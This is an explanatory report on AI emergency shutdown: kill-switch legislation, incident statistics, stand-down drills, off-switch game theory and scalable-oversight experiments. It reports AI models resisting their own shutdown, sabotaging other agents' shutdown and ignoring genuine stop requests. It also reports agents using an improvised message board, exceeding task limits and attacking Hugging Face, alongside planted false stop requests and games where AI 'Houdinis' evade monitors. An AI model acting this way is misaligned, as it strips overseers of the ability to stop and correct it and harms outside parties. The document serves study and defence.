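The definition of an incident also excludes "structured testing", which could cause disputes over tests that affect outsiders. During an internal OpenAI test, for instance, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop, but not expressly to test it before an emergency. The government's audit comes after an order, when a failure to stop would already matter.

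The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) described the bill as stalled by 20 September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports on other bills, including one that would have the US standards institute, NIST, write guidelines for controlling agents. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate "emergency button" bill.

On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a group of experts to recommend safeguards for the most advanced models. According to Financial Express, these would include emergency shutdown mechanisms, and independent bodies would continually check that they work. His office named four advisers five days later. The order doesn't yet require developers to build a shutdown mechanism. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required one.

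Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* mentions an MP's proposal to amend forthcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control. It also notes that British export controls could cover AI, but these exist mainly to prevent transfers abroad, so they are poorly suited to stopping a system inside the country.

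### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

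| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The means existed, but nobody had the authority to require their use | 506 |
| The necessary technology was missing | 126 |

About 80 per cent of incidents therefore involved no stop. In 340 of these, someone could have acted, so Financial Express is wrong to write that they all had "no usable stop". A usable stop was missing in 632 cases, 52 per cent of the total, and in four-fifths of those the missing element was authority. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, which American courts kept using despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias.

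Most of the stops that did occur came from institutions. Companies withdrew 76 systems, public agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system stopped only 32.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems with no usable stop, where the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in only 5. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the study provides very little evidence about systems like the purchasing one.

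The coding rules also affect the main result. A system counted as stopped only if someone interrupted it during the harm or while it was still operating, so withdrawing a robot days after a single collision did not count. The rules classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Perez acknowledges that someone who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening this content would call many of these gaps technical.

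Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The study has no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five, so the coding may be wrong even where the models agree.

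The database is also biased, because people rarely report harms that someone prevented. The 80 per cent figure describes reported incidents, not the chance that a stop will fail. The 340 unused stops are still a warning that a company can have a working switch and not use it.

### Cutting the network and the model

According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in guidance published in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models.

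When money is about to leave, it is usually safer for the purchasing company to cut the network route to the bank before it cuts the link to the model. If it cuts only the link, the agents receive no new decisions, but the harness can still send a transfer that the model has already requested. Cutting the route blocks that transfer, although the agents can keep working and may look for another route.

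Cutting the network connection can also cause problems. If the connection drops just after the payment agent submits a transfer, the company may not know whether the bank accepted it, and sending it again could pay the supplier twice. Someone has to call the bank about every transfer whose status is unclear. The cut might also block the operator's commands, so the control layer needs a separate connection.

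The NCSC also recommends giving agents access only to what they need and watching for attempts to gain more. Narrower permissions make an emergency stop easier because there are fewer connections to cut and fewer systems to check afterwards. IT Brew quotes a security specialist who recommends credentials that expire after a set time. These limit the damage if revocation fails, since a ten-minute credential soon stops working anyway.

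### Running a stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends testing agents this way while they work as a team, and giving them no access to real systems until they pass.

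The purchasing company could run the drill with a test bank account, a test mail server and copies of its records:

1. **Prepare a realistic load.** Start the planner, its three agents and several subagents. Include a half-finished order, a queued e-mail and a transfer scheduled for later. Make a list of everything running from the servers' own records, because the planner's list may be incomplete.
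2. **Give the order.** The finance officer or his deputy uses the same telephone numbers, accounts and approvals as in a real emergency. At least one drill should take place outside office hours.
3. **Revoke access.** Staff withdraw credentials, cut the network routes and disconnect the agents from their models, including any backup model.
4. **Verify that access is gone.** Someone tries each revoked credential on a harmless test action. The bank and mail server should refuse it, even if the company's dashboard already says "stopped".
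5. **Look for remaining work.** Staff check for queued messages, automatic retries, scheduled jobs and surviving subagents. They keep watching past the time of the scheduled transfer.
6. **Measure the time.** The clock starts with the alert and stops at the last external effect or the last moment at which one was still possible.
7. **Restore the system.** A named person confirms that the records are consistent, issues new credentials and restarts the agents in stages, with payments last.

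The stopping time is easy to underestimate. Suppose the officer gives the order at 10:00 and the dashboard reports ten seconds later that every agent has stopped. A queued e-mail still goes out at 10:04, and a credential for the supplier database works until 10:15, so the stop took fifteen minutes. The slowest route determines the stopping time, so an average across all components would be misleading.

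The time it takes to stop a system includes the time people spend deciding whether to stop it. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress its staff have 30 minutes to verify whether an alert is genuine. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 180 calls in that time. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Another option is to hold external effects automatically while a person checks the alert, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive than it would be with a full shutdown.

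One successful drill proves little about reliability. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. The company should vary the conditions, for example by making one server unreachable or the finance officer unavailable, and repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool, a component or a model provider.

### When a shutdown costs too much

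Emergency shutdown is easiest to justify when the possible harm is large, fast and hard to reverse. Someone who must first get a court order or wait for a committee may act too late. But a shutdown can do harm too, particularly if hospitals, utilities or thousands of small companies depend on the same model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that an overly aggressive shutdown switch could disrupt business operations overnight. Another security executive also warns in ITPro that smaller companies face more risk because they often depend on the same few models.

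A rough comparison helps decide how much evidence to require. A stop is worth ordering if

qH > D

where q is the chance that the alert is genuine, H is the harm that the stop would prevent if it is, and D is the cost of the disruption. Suppose a suspicious transfer puts €20,000 at risk. If stopping all purchasing for a day costs €10,000, the company should do so only if the alert is more likely than not to be genuine. If holding payments to that one supplier costs €200, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. Narrow stops let people act earlier, on weaker evidence.

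The same reasoning applies to a national order, but the sums are much larger. If shutting down a model cost each of 10,000 businesses $10,000, the total would be $100 million, which is also the amount of damage that counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. A complete shutdown could then cost as much as the harm it was meant to prevent. It would still make sense if many lives were at risk, or if narrower measures had failed.

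This is a strong argument for the bill's graduated measures and against relying on a single switch. To limit the damage from a mistaken stop order, Perez adds that the order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire unless renewed, and state who may approve a restart. These safeguards matter even to the purchasing company, which would be too small for the bill to cover. If the government stopped its model provider, the company would need a list of urgent orders, a way to pay invoices by hand, and enough people who still know how to handle both.

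## Do components that accept being stopped still do so in a group?

A block at the bank gateway stops a transfer whether or not the payment agent cooperates, but many everyday stops need cooperation. When the maintenance manager cancels her request, she sends the planner a message, and the planner has to stop its own work and tell the agents below it to stop theirs. If an agent keeps working anyway, someone has to use a control that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

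Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop or correct it. Most of the theory concerns one agent and one person. In a modular system, agents that would each accept being stopped when working alone may behave differently once they respond to one another.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot "prefers" an option only in the sense that it estimates that option to have the highest expected value.

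Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options have these expected values:

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Wait, if the person always judges correctly:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person knows something the robot does not. She allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting keeps the possible gain and removes the possible loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person judges correctly. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. They define the incentive to wait as

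Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the chance that the person allows it, and E stands for the expected value. In the example, Δ is 6.

Human error weakens this incentive. If the person makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, she allows 80 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. If she is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, the robot does better to switch itself off than to wait for her decision.

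The robot's certainty weakens the incentive too. In the table, switching off is always worth 0.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act | Wait, no human error | Wait, 20% human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the person errs 20 per cent of the time, the robot will bypass her once it is more than about 89 per cent sure that the action is good. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly sure will also bypass the person, when she most needs to stop it.

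Asking a reviewer who approves almost everything can be worse than dropping the action. If the person in this example allowed every good action but blocked only 13.6 per cent of bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, waiting for their decision would be worth about −0.9, so the robot should drop the action without asking.

People probably make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth −3 about 5 per cent of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple test for this case. If the robot's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing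 to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

The robot has less incentive to wait when the expected value is far from zero, and more when uncertainty is greater. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) extend the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and find that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot that could learn this another way might gain by disabling the switch first and deciding what to do later.

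The result also requires the robot to treat a stop as evidence about the person's interests. If it treats a stop as a random event, it has nothing to gain by waiting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that care only about the outcomes of their choices, not about whether they have tampered with the switch. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the stop.

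### Two agents and one off switch

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents that choose at the same time. Each can act, wait or switch itself off. The agents and the person all receive the same payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be. If any agent waits, the person chooses among the options still open to her and is as prone to mistakes as before.

An agent is individually corrigible if, with all the others switched off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. The group definition uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all its agents to wait, and if in every equilibrium waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues leave out equilibria in which agents choose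 at random.

In the worked example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each would be worth alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. When β is also 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were off. Each cell below gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

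| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, each expects about 0.4. But agent 1 expects slightly more, 0.41, if it launches its campaign without asking. The manager can then no longer choose to run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. The only equilibrium is for both to act, and both agents expect less from it than if they had both waited. Each bypasses the manager because it expects her to make mistakes that favour the other campaign, and neither places any value on staying switched on.

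Whether agents that are corrigible individually remain so in a group depends on how the values of their actions combine. If the values are added together, individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group, however many there are, because the other agents' work adds the same amount to each of an agent's options and so doesn't change their ranking.

If the values do not add up, the guarantee fails. Agrawal and colleagues show that agent 1 will wait while agent 2 acts only if its marginal contribution,

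z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

passes the test for a single agent, where f(u₁, u₂) is the value of both actions together. In the advertising case, z is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 acts. Sharing the budget has reduced its expected gain a little and its uncertainty a lot.

Even a small interaction between agents can make one act when it would have waited alone. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action, with the same uncertainty as before, would wait alone. If its action and the other agent's together bring a fixed bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, which is over the limit. In the purchasing system, two agents are close to the additive case if they buy unrelated parts from separate budgets, but not if they share a budget or can earn a joint discount from one supplier.

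The margin in the advertising case is small (0.41 against 0.39), but Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining values. All of these failures depend on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option available, waiting would be at least as good as any other choice, because it leaves her the most options. Agrawal and colleagues make this point for agents that know the values for certain, but the same reasoning applies to uncertain agents. In this model, an unreliable reviewer lets more bad actions through and also gives the agents a reason not to ask.

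Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the values of different agents' actions roughly add up, or giving agents rewards that account for their effects on one another. Designers could also reward agents explicitly for waiting together. The analysis leaves out many features of modular systems, including messages between agents, choices made in sequence, several people in charge, and an orchestrator with authority over the other agents. Agrawal and colleagues expect that some of these could help and others could make matters worse. For example, an agent that moves first could show that it is willing to wait, but agents that can communicate can also mislead one another.

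In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Each country gains 6 if both agents wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. Both outcomes are equilibria, so what each agent does depends on what it expects the other to do. This example falls outside their formal framework, but it suggests that letting each agent see that the others are waiting is a simple precaution in similar cases.

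### Learning from interruptions

Safe interruptibility is about what an agent learns from past stops, while the off-switch game is about its choice before a stop. Suppose a delivery robot learns from rewards, and people often stop it near a staircase. If it attributes the lost rewards to its route, it may learn to avoid the staircase or the people, when they only wanted to prevent an accident.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with a single learner. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, the paper models an interruption as a forced change to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Within certain limits on how often interruptions occur, some off-policy learning methods, such as Q-learning, still find the policy that would have been best without them. These methods can estimate the value of one policy while the agent follows another, so the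 agent can be stopped without learning that its chosen actions were bad.

When several agents learn together, an agent can also learn from interruptions to the others. If people keep stopping one robot in a corridor, the robot behind it may learn to avoid the corridor. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi and colleagues give two conditions that are sufficient to prevent this when agents observe one another's actions. The interruptions must still allow the agents to explore all their options, and the way an agent updates its estimates must not depend on how often interruptions occur. Agents that observe only their own actions also need a signal when an interruption happens, so that they can discard what they observed during it.

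These results apply only partly to language-model agents. Most such agents do not retrain their models while they work, so they cannot learn a lasting habit from a pause, although it may stay in the context for the rest of the run. The problem returns if a developer later trains a model on records of agents' work and counts every run that a person stopped as a failure, because this rewards behaviour that avoids stops. The developer can leave those runs out or mark them, which follows the same idea as El Mhamdi and colleagues' signal, but their proofs cover much simpler learners and do not guarantee the same result for a large neural network.

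The off-switch game is even harder to apply directly. A language model does not report a reliable estimate of what an action is worth to the finance officer, so nobody can check whether it is within the limit for waiting. The theory can help designers identify risky arrangements, such as agents that compete for one budget under a careless reviewer. Researchers have to test language models to find out how often they accept a stop.

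### Rates of interference in tests

The following rates all come from tests, not from real incidents.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The three most capable resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* repeated part of this test with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed to allow shutdown. It resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent stop requests to seven models during programming and other computer tasks. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task.

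Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on tests at two University of California campuses in which all seven models interfered with the shutdown of another model at a fictional company, one of them in up to 99.7 per cent of trials. Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They found interference with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs and 8.4 per cent of control runs, according to Financial Express.

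Models also seem to respond differently to their own shutdown when other agents are present. Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another model and in 1 per cent when it did not.

The 38.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the conditions. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), Knecht and colleagues asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, so that they could not be interfering with a shutdown in order to finish a task. Interference was more common when there were more agents or the shutdown seemed more final. It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar or the surroundings made shutdown seem routine. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not end it. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated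 it, but the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

The purchasing agents normally have unrelated tasks, so 38.3 per cent is probably much too high for them. A supervising agent that has to shut down other agents works in conditions closer to those in which interference was common. It is therefore safer for the control layer to send a stop to each agent directly than to rely on one agent to stop another.

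None of these experiments confirms the multi-agent off-switch game. In the game, agents bypass a person because they expect her to make a serious mistake, while in the experiments they interfered with a shutdown that did not threaten anything they had been told to value. These are two separate reasons why tests of individual agents may not predict how a group behaves.

### Artificial scenarios and unclear instructions

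Critics argue that such tests show little about real use. Thorstad notes that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which the models could do no serious harm. The models had a job to complete and no reason to think the shutdown had any purpose except to interrupt it. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but remained at 72 per cent for Grok 4. Giving the shutdown instruction priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Thorstad also cites work by Google DeepMind researchers in which three leading models stopped resisting completely when the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

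Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) than in the user's message. A company therefore cannot assume that putting its rule about stopping in the system prompt makes the rule stronger.

Kahn describes another Google DeepMind study, which attributes earlier results to the wording of the tests. Many of the prompts stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves, and the researchers found that companies hardly ever use it in practice. Dawn Song, who led the University of California tests, replied that her team's prompts did not contain such language. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reports resistance even when users explicitly instructed the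 models to comply, and reproduces the behaviour in two harnesses that companies use. These results counter the objection about wording, but the scenarios are still invented.

Biyani and colleagues designed their method to answer both objections. They take the record of a task in progress, insert a stop request, and see what the model does next. The model can check the sender's digital signature, so it does not have to guess whether the request is genuine. The tests use 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions in which software developers worked with an agent. Seven models were tested with six versions of the request, inserted at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. Outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a test as a test if it was built from a developer's session.

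They also ran a smaller set without the signature check, and planted false stop requests in the files and data that some models read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply with a genuine request, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a false request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
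| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The critics are partly right about ambiguity. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine stop requests when it could not check them, and none when it could. Ignoring a request that can't be checked can also be sensible, because the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily were the easiest to stop with false ones. A fraudster who can get text into the research agent's context could use a false request to halt the company's purchasing.

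Ambiguity does not explain every failure to comply. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Some of the others look like confusion, such as the 18.5 per cent in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone stopping. Four of the seven models complied every time in these sessions.

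On the two benchmarks, most models that failed to comply continued with the next step of the task without announcing a refusal. A control layer that checks only for refusals would miss these cases.

Low failure rates can also add up in a group. Suppose the planner, its three agents and twelve subagents each ignore 1.4 per cent of stop requests, the average in the developers' sessions. If their failures are independent, there is about a 20 per cent chance that at least one of the sixteen keeps running. At 3.6 per cent, the average on Terminal-Bench, the chance is about 44 per cent. Agents built on the same model may instead fail together, in which case fewer group stops would fail, but those that did would leave several agents running at once.

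Biyani and colleagues tested one agent at a time, so their rates do not include any effect the agents have on one another. The purchasing company could measure that effect in its own system during a stand-down drill. Before revoking any access, staff would send all sixteen components a signed request to stop and record which continue. They could then repeat the request to each component separately and compare the results.

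## Do control layers stay effective as components become more capable?

The results of a stand-down drill apply only to the models used in it. When the purchasing company replaces those models with more capable ones, some of its controls may get weaker while others work as before. Which controls weaken depends on what the new models do better.

### Four kinds of capability

A newer model might act faster, work longer without help, produce outputs that are harder to judge, or have better knowledge of the control layer.

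| Change in the component | Controls it weakens | Controls it leaves mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Faster action | Live watching; alerts that a person must read before anything stops | Gates that hold an action until someone approves it; limits on actions per hour |
| Longer unattended work | Checks on single actions; instructions given at the start | Permissions that expire; total budgets |
| Outputs that are harder to judge | Approval by a reviewer; monitors that score outputs | Limits on where an output can go; facts that a person can check elsewhere |
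| Better knowledge of the control layer | Fixed alert thresholds; planted tests; gates with a way around them | Limits that hold even if the component has read the rules, provided the software has no flaw |

As components get faster, the people who review their work are the first to come under pressure. If the payment agent prepares 60 transfers an hour and the finance officer needs five minutes for each, he can review only 12, and the queue grows by 48 every hour. The gate still holds every transfer, and fails only if the company starts approving them in bulk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the problem becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many agents. Agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

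Long tasks let small errors accumulate, which is a reason to monitor whole trajectories. They can also change what a component attempts. In its technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to exceed the limits of their task the longer they could work on it. An agent's persistence does not, however, extend a permission that is set to expire after one afternoon.

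When outputs are hard to judge, reviewers may not notice that they are missing errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when the work has become too difficult for them. Permissions still limit the damage, but they don't prevent mistakes within the permitted options, such as the research agent choosing a poor supplier from the approved list.

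Knowledge of the control layer matters most for rules with a threshold. A component that has read the rules can split a large payment into two that each fall below the approval limit, though a daily limit would still hold. Monitors are also limited by the reasoning and actions they can observe. OpenAI has reported that monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from such evidence, decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

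### Rating the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how scalable oversight, by which they mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, changes as the gap in ability grows. They set up games between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight.

Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

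P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 per cent chance, and a rating 400 points below the Houdini's gives it about 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill in a game stays flat until a model has the minimum ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The pattern appeared in a simple counting game for which the models wrote programs.

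The next four games resemble oversight more closely. The percentages below are estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of oversight levels for each game.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% | Both roles improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
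| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | A monitor prevents a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change |

The Debate result looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, better models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, performance in both roles changed little.

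The Backdoor Code result is less worrying than it first appears. A Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input. More capable models were better programmers and produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for oversight tasks that favour the Guard from the start and in which the Guard gains more from extra ability. In the purchasing system, checking an account number against a signed contract is such a task, but judging whether an agent negotiated honestly across forty e-mails probably isn't.

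### Why more levels can help or hurt

If an overseer is too weak to supervise the strongest system directly, it could supervise a slightly stronger system, which would then supervise an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each system must pass oversight before it becomes the next overseer, and the chain fails if any level fails.

In their simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Their formula can then be written as

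P = [1 + 10^((S/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where S is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of levels, and A is the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Levels | Success if the Guard has a 400-point advantage | Success if neither role has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
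| 10 | 23% | less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 9% | less than 0.01% |

With four levels, each Guard supervises a system only 200 points above it and succeeds about 76 per cent of the time. With twenty levels, each Guard succeeds about 89 per cent of the time, but there are so many chances to fail that the chain does no better than a single level. If the game doesn't favour the Guard, extra levels only create more points where the chain can fail.

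In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of levels rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two levels were best over a middle range of gaps, but one was best for large gaps because Houdinis gained more from extra ability than Guards did. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap grew, even with the best number of levels.

Unlike an ordinary management hierarchy, this kind of chain depends on a stepwise increase in ability from one level to the next. If the purchasing company adds a supervising agent built on the same model as the agents below it, the new agent can filter out routine problems, but it does not narrow the gap between the finance officer and those agents.

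A chain that succeeds once must succeed again with the next generation of models. Engels and colleagues express the cumulative risk as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to 50 per cent. If a company repeats the process once a year and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently, the half-life is about 6.6 years.

### From games to deployed systems

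The percentages are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues used 14 models with Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap they could test was 274 points. They extrapolated the results at 400 points from the fitted lines. The strongest model was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, and later models may not follow the same lines. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure which answers people like.

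The models deceived because their prompts told them to, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the escape had worked, so a Houdini only had to describe a plausible plan, not carry it out. The experiments tested only one level of oversight at a time. The formula for several levels treats them as independent, but a system that deceives its overseer could deliberately approve a bad successor.

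*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an earlier finding that weak language models can judge strong ones in some settings but fail when the gap in capability becomes too large. It also cites evidence that feedback on each step of a mathematical argument works significantly better than feedback on the answer alone. A company could apply this by having reviewers check where a quote came from as well as the final order.

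*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for agents that act in sequence after deployment. It combines statistical calibration with techniques that make an agent cautious. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, so evidence about oversight in practice has to come from simpler kinds of monitoring, including the kind that failed at OpenAI.

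### The Hugging Face incident from the overseers' side

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked the company Hugging Face after communicating through a shared software repository. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, and its times are in UTC.

| Date | What staff or monitors found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not have a clear picture of this |
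| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the repository failed, staff found that someone had gained administrator access | Took it offline, revoked agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
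| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the evaluation |
| 23 to 29 July | Staff found one more version of the model after reporting the whole family shut down | Shut it down on 29 July |

OpenAI began the final stop 22 days after the June alert and 54 days after the first sighting. The main attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

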